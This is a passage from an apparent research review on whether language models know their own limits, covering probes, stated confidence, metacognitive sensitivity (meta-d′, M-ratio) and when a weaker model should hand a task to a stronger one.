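| Model | Trained on | Partial correlation with own success | Partial correlation with OLMoE's success | Macro F1, model's decisions | Macro F1, OLMoE rule |
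|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In every row, the decisions follow the model's own success more closely than they follow OLMoE's. They also beat the OLMoE rule, although the model had only the text of each problem, while the rule used the results of 32 attempts. But even at 0.32, the model's own success accounts for only about 10% of the variation in decisions that OLMoE's success leaves unexplained.

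A single comparison model may not be enough to show that these apparent signs of self-knowledge are real. Suppose each problem has a general level of difficulty for language models, and that, ignoring signs, this difficulty has a correlation of 0.90 with Qwen3-1.7B's success rate, 0.74 with OLMoE's and 0.45 with the decisions. Suppose also that nothing else links these three quantities. The formula then gives partial correlations of 0.26 and 0.09, the same as in the first row, even though the model has no self-knowledge. Similar assumptions reproduce the other three rows.

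This explanation only requires OLMoE to be less typical than the two Qwen models. Yang and colleagues checked that 32 attempts measure OLMoE's success rate reliably, but if OLMoE is atypical, that rate is still a poor measure of how hard a question is for models in general. The average success rate of many models would be a better control.

Yang and colleagues also swapped the trained models, so that one model decided which questions another would keep. Qwen3-1.7B could solve 78.2% of the questions and kept 78.5% when it decided for itself. If the 8-billion-parameter model had decided, it would have kept 89.2%, 11 points more than it could solve. That suggests the training had taught each model about its own level. But the two larger models also did better with Qwen3-1.7B deciding for them, keeping about 3.5 points too few questions, than when they decided for themselves and kept 7 points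 too many. The figures also measure only how many questions a model keeps, not whether it keeps the right ones, and Yang and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

### Predicting one model from another

If models mostly fail on the same questions, one model should help predict another's failures, even when the second is much more capable. In 2024, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* reported using smaller, weaker models to predict with high accuracy whether a frontier model would answer a factual question correctly. Much of the information needed for the prediction is therefore available outside the frontier model.

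A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A question-only probe reads them after the model has processed a question but before it starts its answer, and predicts whether the answer will be right. Cencerrado and colleagues used such probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025). If a probe predicts well, the activations it reads might encode the model's private knowledge of its own limits, or just a good description of the question.

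Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than other models' activations do. To predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and others on the activations of similar-sized Qwen and Gemma models reading the same question. On the full question sets, Llama's own activations gave no consistent advantage, and neither did Qwen's when predicting Qwen's correctness. Gemma's gave a small advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics.

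But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. A probe that learned when Gemma would succeed would therefore be right about Llama most of the time. So Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave the better predictions for all three models. In mathematics they still gave no advantage, and on one set of school problems they usually did worse.

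The factual advantage also grew with depth. It was absent in the network's early layers and appeared between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that models retrieve facts from memory in these layers. Models differ in which facts they remember, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

The advantage is small, though. One version of the test added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. The published gaps from that version imply that the original three models' own probes had AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models disagreed, compared with about 0.75 on all factual questions. That is discouraging for delegation, because the choice of model matters only on questions where the models disagree. A larger gap in skill might make disagreements easier to predict, but most of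 these comparisons were between models of similar size.

Training a model to decide for itself may make better use of the same information than a probe does. Yang and colleagues also tried a probe that left the 4-billion-parameter model unchanged. The probe scored a macro F1 of 0.71 in mathematics and 0.56 in science, compared with 0.85 and 0.67 for the model after reinforcement learning.

### What models say they can answer

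Stated confidence seems to depend even more on how hard a question is for models in general. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six tests. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were harder, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it.

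They then took a typical model for each test, asked it about every question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. For comparison, they used the average of one answer from each of the models. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the typical model would succeed:

| Test | Model | Its own judgement | All models' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
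| General knowledge (SQuAD) | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Law (LegalBench) | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Competition mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The whole group's average judgment predicted whether Claude 3 Haiku could answer a general-knowledge question more accurately than Claude 3 Haiku's own judgment did. The average can do this without any knowledge about Claude 3 Haiku, because averaging cancels out individual models' errors in judging difficulty.

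Moran and Whiting also looked at questions where one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. The more confident model should do better on these if the models know their own strengths. But the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in success was only 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.03 for competition mathematics. Even this small correlation disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy.

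The easier mathematics test seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.07 that didn't depend on differences in accuracy. The effect came mainly from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then said yes. This can be a good way to decide whether to delegate, but it takes as much computation as attempting the problem, which is why Barkan and colleagues turned hidden reasoning off for some models.

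The models' shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On general knowledge, it correlated with actual shared difficulty at 0.59 across all questions, but the correlation fell to 0.23 after excluding questions on which nearly all the models agreed in their confidence or their results. Much of this shared sense was therefore the ability to recognise very easy and nearly impossible questions.

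These models had no special training in self-assessment, and they could answer only yes or no. The results don't rule out that training like Yang and colleagues' teaches a model something specific to its own abilities.

### Knowing which kinds of task are hard

Delegation decisions often cover a whole kind of task, such as whether a model that reads images should hand over all its charts. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) gave models a description of each kind of visual task and two sample questions, then asked how many of 100 such questions they would get right. Kim and Moon compared these predictions with the models' actual results on 11 kinds of task, including counting objects, reading text and judging distance.

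The 26 open models in this part of the study (ones that anyone can download) predicted on average that they would get 84% of questions right, but got 72%. Their predictions were also a poor guide to which tasks they would do badly on. GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted 80% accuracy on spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics, but scored 88% and 52%. Even GPT-6.1 Terra, whose average prediction was within a percentage point of its actual accuracy, predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, but got 94% of those questions right, one of its best results.

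Kim and Moon compared the predictions for two kinds of task at a time, giving more weight to larger differences in accuracy. The open models picked the harder kind 52% of the time. Predicting from the other models' average accuracy picked it out 94% of the time. So the open models could have improved greatly just by learning what is hard for models in general.

The same gap appeared when Kim and Moon simulated delegation. They handed tasks to a stronger system, which they assumed was always right, starting with the kinds of task that had the lowest predicted accuracy. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, ordering by the open models' own predictions scored 0.02, while ordering by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

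Unlike Yang and colleagues, Kim and Moon tested for self-knowledge while holding fixed the average accuracy of many other models instead of one. The partial correlation between a model's predictions and its own accuracy averaged 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero.

They then trained three of the models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Training improved the models' estimates of their overall accuracy, which were 13 to 16 points too high on average before training and within about 2 points afterwards. But the models still picked the harder of two new kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time.

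The models could have learned much of what they learned just as easily from another model's results. Training on their own accuracy raised the average score in the delegation test from 0.10 to 0.59, while training on a different model's accuracy raised it to 0.49. With only three models, the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 may not mean much.

Information specific to each model did appear once the model started answering. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without grading the answers, and averaged the probabilities that the model assigned to them. The partial correlation between this average and the model's accuracy rose to 0.26. Other models' probabilities on the same questions gave −0.01, so the average wasn't just a measure of how hard the questions were. An operator who regularly handles similar tasks could use a short trial like this to help decide which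 kinds to delegate, but this isn't possible when a phone gets a single unfamiliar request.

### Can a model look inward?

Philosophers and psychologists call knowledge of one's own current mental state *introspection*. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines it for language models as a model's access to facts about itself that can't be worked out from its training data. A model with such access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even when the other model is more capable and has been trained on many examples of that behaviour.

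In "Looking Inward", researchers trained Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a prompt would be an even number or what the second character of the reply would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour with further training, and its predictions about itself changed to match, although the new training included no such predictions.

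The advantage was limited to simple behaviour, such as the second character of a reply. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and training them to predict themselves didn't help with related tasks. Writing a working program is more like writing a story, so the advantage may not extend to it.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objected to this kind of comparison because two models with different training data or built-in tendencies may find different things easy to learn. GPT-4o might be poor at learning Llama's habits because its own are different, while Llama already has the habits being tested. Llama would then do better than GPT-4o without inspecting itself, and a near-copy of Llama might do almost as well as Llama.

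A later experiment avoids the problem because it needs no second model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used steering to add a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. Detecting an added concept is also very different from predicting whether a program will work.

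Delegation doesn't require introspection in this sense. A router trained on a weaker model's graded answers can learn that the model is bad at reading charts, which is as useful as the model identifying the weakness through introspection. Introspection would matter most when there are no graded answers to learn from, as with a new kind of task.

### When shared difficulty is enough

Knowing which questions are hard for models in general is enough to decide when to delegate if the weaker model fails mostly on those questions and the stronger model can solve them. The probe results suggest that mathematics is closer to this case than factual recall is. A model with unusual training fits it less well. For example, if a company trains a small model on its own contracts, the average results of other models will overstate how much help the small model needs with contracts and may understate how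 much it needs with everything else.

A model that ranks questions by shared difficulty still needs a threshold that suits its own level, which it can get from a small set of marked answers. The value of knowing more than that depends on the budget. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models solve 50 easy ones and fail 20 very hard ones. The stronger model solves the other 30 and the weaker model solves 15 of them, so the weaker model scores 65 alone and the stronger one scores 80.

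With a budget of 15 calls, delegating the hardest questions first doesn't raise the score, because the stronger model fails them too. If the weaker model has learned not to delegate those and instead delegates 15 of the middle 30 at random, the pair scores 72.5 on average. If it knows which of the middle 30 it would fail, the pair scores 80. With a budget of 30 calls, it can delegate all of the middle 30, and the pair still scores 80. Knowing which of them it would fail would then save 15 calls but add no correct answers.

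## Can knowing that one lacks a skill be separated from having it?

The weaker model in the last example saves 15 calls if it knows which of the middling questions it would fail, but an old argument from psychology implies that it can't know this.

### The argument that they are one skill

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the lack of skill that causes people to make mistakes also stops them from noticing those mistakes. For example, someone who never learned when to write "whom" will get it wrong and miss the error when rereading, because spotting it requires knowing the rule.

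*Why we think we know more than we do* describes four experiments. In some of them, students in the bottom quarter put themselves at about the 60th percentile when they were at about the 10th.

Much of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, for the reasons given earlier, but the argument has other support. Poor performers are also worse at judging other people's answers (Ehrlinger, 2008), which vanity can't explain. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites evidence that people without expertise in a subject are worse at telling who else has it. If the argument is right, teaching poor performers the skill should also show them how badly they had been doing. Kruger and Dunning reported this after teaching students some logic.

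The argument is strongest where checking an answer requires knowing the subject, as with a proof that has a subtle gap, a legal opinion or a translation. A weaker model can check such work only against its own faulty understanding. But Kruger and Dunning said only that the skills needed to do a task and to judge the result are often the same, and for some tasks they clearly aren't.

### Knowing without the skill

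Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Similarly, a model can run its program against tests and detect a failure even if it can't fix the program. This works for puzzles, calculations and code that comes with good tests. Checking requires a finished attempt, so it suits a cascade, in which the weaker model tries first.

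Noticing that a task is unfamiliar also takes no skill at it, and can be done before any attempt. Someone who speaks no Hungarian knows not to try translating a Hungarian poem. A model could likewise notice that a name or a programming language is rare without knowing anything else about it. This method fails on hard questions that look ordinary, such as a number theory problem that can be stated in one short sentence of common words.

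Using a record of past failures requires even less knowledge of the subject. A clerk who sees that a model got 40 of its last 50 tax questions wrong can send the next one to a stronger model without knowing any tax law. This works only if someone has graded the earlier questions and the new one resembles them. Kim and Moon trained models to predict their own accuracy on visual tasks. Training a model on a different model's results moved its predictions towards that other model's accuracy, so the predictions followed whatever record the training supplied. Without such training, models seem to use these records poorly. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which language models struggled to adjust their confidence to how they had just performed, while people did not.

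The clerk can't tell from the record which of the next ten tax questions the model will get right, and all ten may look equally familiar. If there is also no easy way to check the answers, none of these methods helps, and Kruger and Dunning's argument applies in full.

### A definition that experiments can test

Self-knowledge and skill are separable if experiments can change each one without changing the other. Skill here means a model's success rate on a given set of tasks, and self-knowledge means how well the model distinguishes its successes from its failures.

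Suppose Models C and D each fail 50 of the same 100 tasks, and each flags 50 as likely failures. Model C flags 45 of its failures and 5 of its successes. Model D flags 25 of each. If a stronger model does all the flagged tasks correctly, it and Model C together solve 95 tasks, while it and Model D solve 75. Models C and D have the same skill and delegate equally often, so the 20-task difference comes entirely from which tasks they flag.

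Even this wouldn't prove that Model C is better at judging its own ability. Its failures might all be on questions in Hungarian, which are easy to spot, while Model D's are scattered among ordinary-looking questions. The most convincing experiments therefore change one model and compare it with the original version on the same tasks.

For a model's self-knowledge to stay fixed while its skill changes, its reports about what it can't do must remain equally accurate, which usually means that they have to change. For example, a model that gets better at arithmetic should flag fewer sums as too hard for it. If it keeps flagging the same ones, its self-knowledge has become worse.

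### Correcting for skill

Another problem is that AUROC tends to rise with skill even if a model gets no better at using the information it has. Psychologists call discrimination *metacognitive sensitivity* and can correct it for skill, using a method that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Maniscalco and Lau.

Take a test made up of true and false statements. Signal detection theory, the source of the method, assumes that each statement gives the model some amount of evidence, positive if it points to "true" and negative if it points to "false". Over all the true statements, the evidence follows a bell curve. Over the false ones, it follows a second curve of the same width, centred lower. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called $d'$, and it measures skill. (Park and colleagues used the same symbol for how well yes-or-no self-reports separate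 known from unknown answers.) If the model has no bias towards either answer,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $d'$ of 1 gives an accuracy of 69%, and a $d'$ of 2 gives 84%.

If the model's confidence is the distance of the evidence from zero, wrong answers tend to get low confidence, because most of them come from evidence close to zero. The model's AUROC is 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 and 0.80 when $d'$ is 2, even though it uses all of its evidence in both cases. The more skilled model appears better at self-assessment only because it has better evidence.

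*Meta-d′* runs this calculation backwards. It is the $d'$ that a model using all its evidence would need in order to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

| | Accuracy | $d'$ | AUROC | Meta-$d'$ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 69% | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Model F | 84% | 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.5 |
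| Model G | 84% | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |

Model E's confidence reflects all of the $d'$ behind its answers, while Model F's reflects only half. The ratio can therefore test Kruger and Dunning's idea. If unskilled people or models have a special problem with judging themselves, their M-ratio should be low. If they only lack evidence, their AUROC will be low but their M-ratio will not. The puzzle experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, described earlier, pointed to a lack of evidence.

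The M-ratio is less useful for choosing a model to deploy. Liu and colleagues relay the advice to choose a model with a high M-ratio, even over a more accurate one, for systems that depend on confidence. In the table, that would mean choosing Model E over Model F, although both rank their answers equally well and Model F gets 15 more right in every 100.

The correction also relies on assumptions that language models don't always meet. It needs a task with two possible answers, or one that researchers can reduce to two, so it fits open-ended work badly. The two bell curves must have equal width, and the confidence must come from the same evidence as the answer. A ratio above 1 means the confidence drew on additional evidence, and *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.44 in one subject. The ratio also depends on how researchers measure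 confidence. Liu and colleagues compare a study that used word probabilities and got ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 with one that used stated confidence and got 0.62 to 0.92, though the two studies tested different models.

### Changing self-knowledge while skill stays fixed

The simplest intervention is to change how the model is asked for its confidence, which can't affect how well it answers. Liu and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which asking for a rating from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 consistently raised the M-ratio. Steyvers and Peters add that the probabilities a model assigns to words usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. These results show that a model's stated confidence can leave out information the model has, but not that this information can improve while skill stays the same.

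Training goes further, as the reinforcement learning that Yang and colleagues used made small models much better at deciding when to delegate and left their accuracy almost unchanged. The training could build on the models' hesitation, which already carried information about their limits. An untrained Qwen model should have delegated 62% to 70% of the questions on which its decision varied from one try to the next, compared with 20% to 34% of all the questions.

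*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found that ten models' stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with their accuracy before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning substantially improved the correlation for all ten models on all five question sets. This is evidence of separability only to the extent that the models' accuracy stayed the same.

A model's confidence can change without its self-knowledge changing. In the quantisation study, training widened the gap between a model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones, but meta-$d'$ on science questions changed by −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.42. The gap can grow without any improvement in how confidence ranks the answers. If a model moves every 60% down to 40% and every 70% up to 90%, for example, the gap grows but the order stays the same. The interval is so wide, though, that the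 training could have considerably helped or harmed the model's self-knowledge without the test detecting it.

*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, from ICML 2026, compares models that reach similar accuracy in different ways. The researchers varied competence by using smaller models, degrading part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, and quantising it, which means storing its numbers less precisely. They also had models answer from evidence supplied with the question. Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration and overconfidence. Partial or out-of-date memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or answering from evidence.

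These models have similar accuracy, so a difference in skill can't explain the difference in overconfidence, though it could in the earlier comparisons of weaker and stronger models. The result also fits the example of the evening-class student of Hungarian. A model that learned the name of a company's previous chief executive can give that name as its answer, but a model that has never come across the company has no name to give.

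The study also found narrow ranges in which models had lost much of their ability but stayed highly confident. A company that compresses a model to fit on a phone could land in one of these ranges, so it should retest the model's confidence after compressing it.

These findings concern how confident models are overall, not whether they are more confident on tasks they are more likely to get right. An older example has the same limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because reward models tend to favour confident answers.

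### Changing skill while self-knowledge stays fixed

Training a model to reason at length usually makes it better at hard problems. *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* reports five experiments, on 17 models from five series, that tested whether this training also makes a model better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Reasoning ability rose reliably with model size, but this metacognitive sensitivity did not. In some series, the smallest models had higher sensitivity than the larger ones.

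The study attributes this to the reasoning itself. Long reasoning traces that varied little between attempts improved performance but made accurate self-evaluation harder. When the researchers trained small models on the traces of large ones, the small models acquired the same weakness. This is the stronger part of the evidence because it comes from an intervention, not only a comparison between models. However, as Liu and colleagues point out, all the tasks involved manipulating digits.

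Research on people suggests how better answers could go with poorer self-evaluation. *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off* examines the rule of collecting evidence until it reaches a fixed level and then answering. No other rule reaches a given accuracy faster. But a person who always stops at 90% certainty has about the same amount of evidence for every answer, so their confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Computer modelling and three experiments with 102 students supported this account. A language model that reasons until its answer looks settled might have the same problem, although nobody has shown that this causes poor self-evaluation in language models.

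Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning aren't a reliable sign of self-knowledge either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models on six benchmarks. Training models to think at length made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements were often uncorrelated or negatively correlated with correct answers. Well-calibrated confidence was among the best signs of a correct answer, but the training didn't consistently increase it.

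Other work finds that skill and sensitivity rise together. Steyvers and Peters say that larger and more sophisticated models tend to have better calibration and sensitivity. Liu and colleagues find the same association in most of the studies they survey, but caution that it rests on few data points, from models that are either very small or very large. Even if models used their evidence equally well at every skill level, AUROC, a measure of sensitivity, would still rise with skill.

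Changing a single model is more informative than comparing models of different sizes. For example, training with the usual reward for right answers made Damani and colleagues' small model much more accurate but no better at ranking its answers. Cacioli adjusted temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Liu and colleagues report that, in Cacioli's results for models trained to follow instructions, either $d'$ or meta-$d'$ changed while the other stayed stable, and which one changed depended on the model family.

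### Reports that outlive the skill

A woman who hasn't played the piano for twenty years may still say that she can play a certain sonata. Her belief was true when she formed it, and it didn't change when she lost the skill.

Similarly, some of the models that Yang and colleagues trained to output only a label lost most of their skill, but their decisions still reflected what they could do before. The 14-billion-parameter model kept only 7% of its accuracy in science. The macro F1 of its decisions, measured against what it could still do, fell from 0.45 to 0.20.

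Lindsey calls a self-report *grounded* if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. A correct report may not be grounded, as when a model calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because it learned the phrase in training. The label-only models' reports were not grounded, because they stayed the same when the models' abilities changed.

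This shows that a model's reports about a skill can be independent of the skill. Self-knowledge can also partly survive losing the skill, although the reports became less accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model kept about half of its accuracy in science, and it could still solve a much larger share of the questions it chose to solve than of those it delegated. The difference was 10.7 times its standard error, the largest for any training method with that model and subject. Yang and colleagues warn that this statistic depends on how many questions fall into each group, so it doesn't prove that the label-only model was the best judge. The difference probably persisted because most questions that were hard before the damage were still hard afterwards, so much of the model's ranking of questions still held even though its threshold was out of date.

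### Known and unknown names

If self-knowledge can change without a change in skill, different parts of a model may produce the two. Lindsey mentions two earlier papers that identified *circuits* (sets of components that together carry out one function) involved in telling known entities, such as people or places, from unknown ones.

A circuit of this kind would give a model self-knowledge that needs no competence, because it can mark a name as unfamiliar, and so give grounds to delegate, even when the model knows nothing about the person. But recognising a name is different from knowing the fact the user wants. A model may have seen a famous chemist's name thousands of times without ever seeing where she went to school. Familiarity with her name then makes it look as if the model knows the answer. This could be one reason why partial memory leads to more overconfidence than complete ignorance,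 though the source-of-competence study didn't examine circuits.

Other work on models' internals points to some separation between confidence and skill. In the Llama-3.1-8B study described earlier, altering certain activations changed the model's confidence reports but left the accuracy of its answers largely unchanged. Sanyal (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, argues that being able to read a model's belief about a task from its activations doesn't mean that changing the belief will change its performance. These results suggest that training could improve a model's confidence reports without disturbing its answers, but also that raising its confidence won't make it more capable.

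### How far they come apart

If self-knowledge and skill were completely separable, any degree of one could occur with any degree of the other. For some tasks, this is impossible. Suppose Model C's 100 tasks are true-or-false questions, and it gets 50 right. It flags 45 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. If it reverses every flagged answer, it gets 90 right. A model that can identify its errors this well would score 50% only if it failed to use that information.

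When a question has four options, a model that knows its answer is wrong can choose from the other three. If Model C replaced each flagged answer with a random choice among the other options, it would correct 15 of the 45 wrong answers and lose the 5 right ones, for a score of 60. Knowing that a program or translation is wrong hardly helps to fix it, because there are so many ways it could be wrong. The gap between self-knowledge and skill can therefore be largest on open-ended work, which is also where checking an answer most often requires the skill itself.

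The evidence supports the view that knowing one lacks a skill can be partly separated from having it, and the source-of-competence study concludes the same. A model's estimate of its overall level and its threshold for delegating can both change a great deal while its skill stays the same. Recognising unfamiliar material takes little skill. Training alone can improve how well a model ranks familiar kinds of tasks by difficulty, though the gains so far are moderate and may partly come from a better sense of what is hard for every model.

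Spotting the flaw in plausible work seems to depend much more on skill, since GLM-5.2 judged finished attempts better than two much smaller models did. None of these experiments made a weaker model judge such work as well as a stronger one without also making it better at doing the work.

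## What changes when a model can ask for help in the middle of a task?

A weaker model that can't tell in advance whether it will succeed may find out by trying, and it doesn't have to finish a long task to do so. If it is fixing a bug and gets the same error all three times it runs the tests, those results are better evidence of its chances than the bug report was.

By the time this evidence appears, the weaker model may have edited the wrong files and built later changes on top of them. The operator will also have paid for all the work up to that point.

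### What a late handover costs

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the price on SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted a weaker model at fixed points, none later than its median number of steps, and had a stronger model finish the job. These are the averages for the tasks on which the weaker model was still working when they interrupted it:

| | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7: solved | Cost per task | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol: solved | Cost per task |
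|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model continues from the full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Stronger model gets the edited files but no record | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Stronger model starts again from scratch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Stronger model alone from the beginning | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |

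Continuing from the full record closed less than half of the gap in both pairs. With the Claude models, discarding Haiku's work and starting again was cheaper and worked better, even counting the cost of the discarded work. One likely reason continuing cost so much is that Opus has to reread Haiku's long record at every step, at Opus's prices.

When Opus started the job and Haiku finished it, Haiku recovered 50% of the gap with Opus's record but only 28% with the edited files alone. Apparently, the record guides a weak model that takes over from a strong one, but hinders the strong model when the order is reversed.

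Ganz and colleagues interrupted the weaker model whether or not it was struggling. A system that picks its moments might do better.

### Handing over as a stopping problem

Deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act, when each new piece of evidence costs something, is a problem that mathematicians call *optimal stopping*. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applied it to delegation. Let $b$ be the estimated chance that the weaker model will succeed if it carries on, $n$ the number of steps it has left and $k$ the cost of each step. As before, $s$ is the stronger model's chance of success and $c$ the cost of calling it, with all costs measured in failed tasks. Finishing alone has an expected cost of $nk + (1-b)$, and handing over has an expected cost of $c + (1-s)$. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

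$$b < s - c + nk$$

This is the earlier delegation rule plus $nk$, the cost of the steps that the weaker model no longer has to take.

Suppose a task takes ten steps that cost 0.01 each, a call to the stronger model costs 0.15, and the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, handing over always has an expected loss of 0.25, made up of 0.15 for the call and 0.10 for the chance that the stronger model fails.

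| Steps done | Estimated chance of success | Cost of finishing alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | Carry on |
| 1 | 88% | 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21 | Carry on |
| 2 | 87% | 0.08 + 0.13 = 0.21 | Carry on |
| 3 | 85% | 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22 | Carry on |
| 4 | 82% | 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24 | Carry on |
| 5 | 70% | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 | Hand over |

This comparison leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the sixth step is a test that will raise the weaker model's estimated chance of success to 95% with a probability of two thirds and lower it to 20% otherwise. The average is still 70%, so the test doesn't make the weaker model more likely to succeed. But if the test goes well, finishing costs only 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, and if it goes badly, the system can still hand the task to the stronger model for 0.25. Waiting costs about 0.15 on average, including the cost of the test,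 so the system should run the test before deciding.

The best policy takes this into account by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares the cost of handing over now with the average cost of taking one more step and choosing well after that. Shaikh proved that under certain assumptions, this policy is still a cut-off on $b$ at each step, though the cut-off can rise and fall during the task. In a simulation, the short-sighted rule handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and the pair got 93.4% right. The full calculation handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and cost less. But a single cut-off, tuned by trial and error, did almost as well, getting 95.8% right at the same cost as the full calculation.

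The formula also assumes that the stronger model does equally well no matter when it takes over. In the Claude experiment, receiving the full record lowered the stronger model's success rate by ten points. In the example, the same drop would raise the cost of handing over to 0.35, which is no better than letting the weaker model finish.

*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) drops the assumption that the stronger model is equally likely to succeed on every task. Its system estimates whether the stronger model would succeed and how much risk should build up before a handover. It beat simpler kinds of routing by 7.4 to 11.1 points at similar cost, but this result also came from a simulation.

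### Estimating success while the model writes

Shaikh also tested the idea on real models, using Qwen coding models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters to solve 257 short Python problems. As the small model wrote, the system kept running averages of three measures of that model's certainty about each token. A simple classifier, fitted on other problems, used these averages to estimate the chance of success, and the system switched to the larger model as soon as the estimate fell below 50%.

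The small model solved 62.3% of the problems alone, and the large one solved 80.9%. Together they solved 74.7%. In that setup, 37% of the problems were handed over to the large model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Handing over the same share at random would have given about 69%. An ordinary cascade, which let the small model finish every answer first, needed 43% more tokens to reach 75.0%.

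Shaikh reports that the early handovers saved enough tokens to offset the large model's answers, so the pair used about as many tokens as the small model alone. The pair would still cost more to run, because the large model has nearly five times as many parameters and each of its tokens therefore costs more.

The estimate was almost useless at the start of an answer, with an AUROC of 0.51, but improved steadily to 0.76 by the end. Stopping early therefore saves tokens but relies on a less reliable estimate. In the long programming jobs described earlier, by contrast, the Sonnet models' stated confidence became less informative as they worked. A short Python function may be too small a task for that problem to appear. The experiment used a constant cut-off, so it did not test the backward calculation.

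Confident mistakes are the main danger. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks produce the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system asked for help less often, even though it needed it just as much.

### Asking for a few words

A weaker model may need help with only one line of a long calculation. In *RelayLLM*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to interrupt their own writing with a command that requests a set number of tokens, such as 30, from a large model. The large model reads the answer so far and writes those tokens, and the small model continues from there.

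The small model first had to learn the command, so the team inserted it at random points in the model's own answers and trained the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning then taught it when to call. The model attempted each question several times, and the reward depended on the whole batch of attempts:

- If any attempt succeeded without help, every unaided success earned 1.5. A success with help earned 1 minus the share of tokens that the large model had written.
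- If only attempts with help succeeded, each attempt without help lost a point.
- If every attempt failed, those that had called for help earned a small reward, equal to the large model's share of the tokens.

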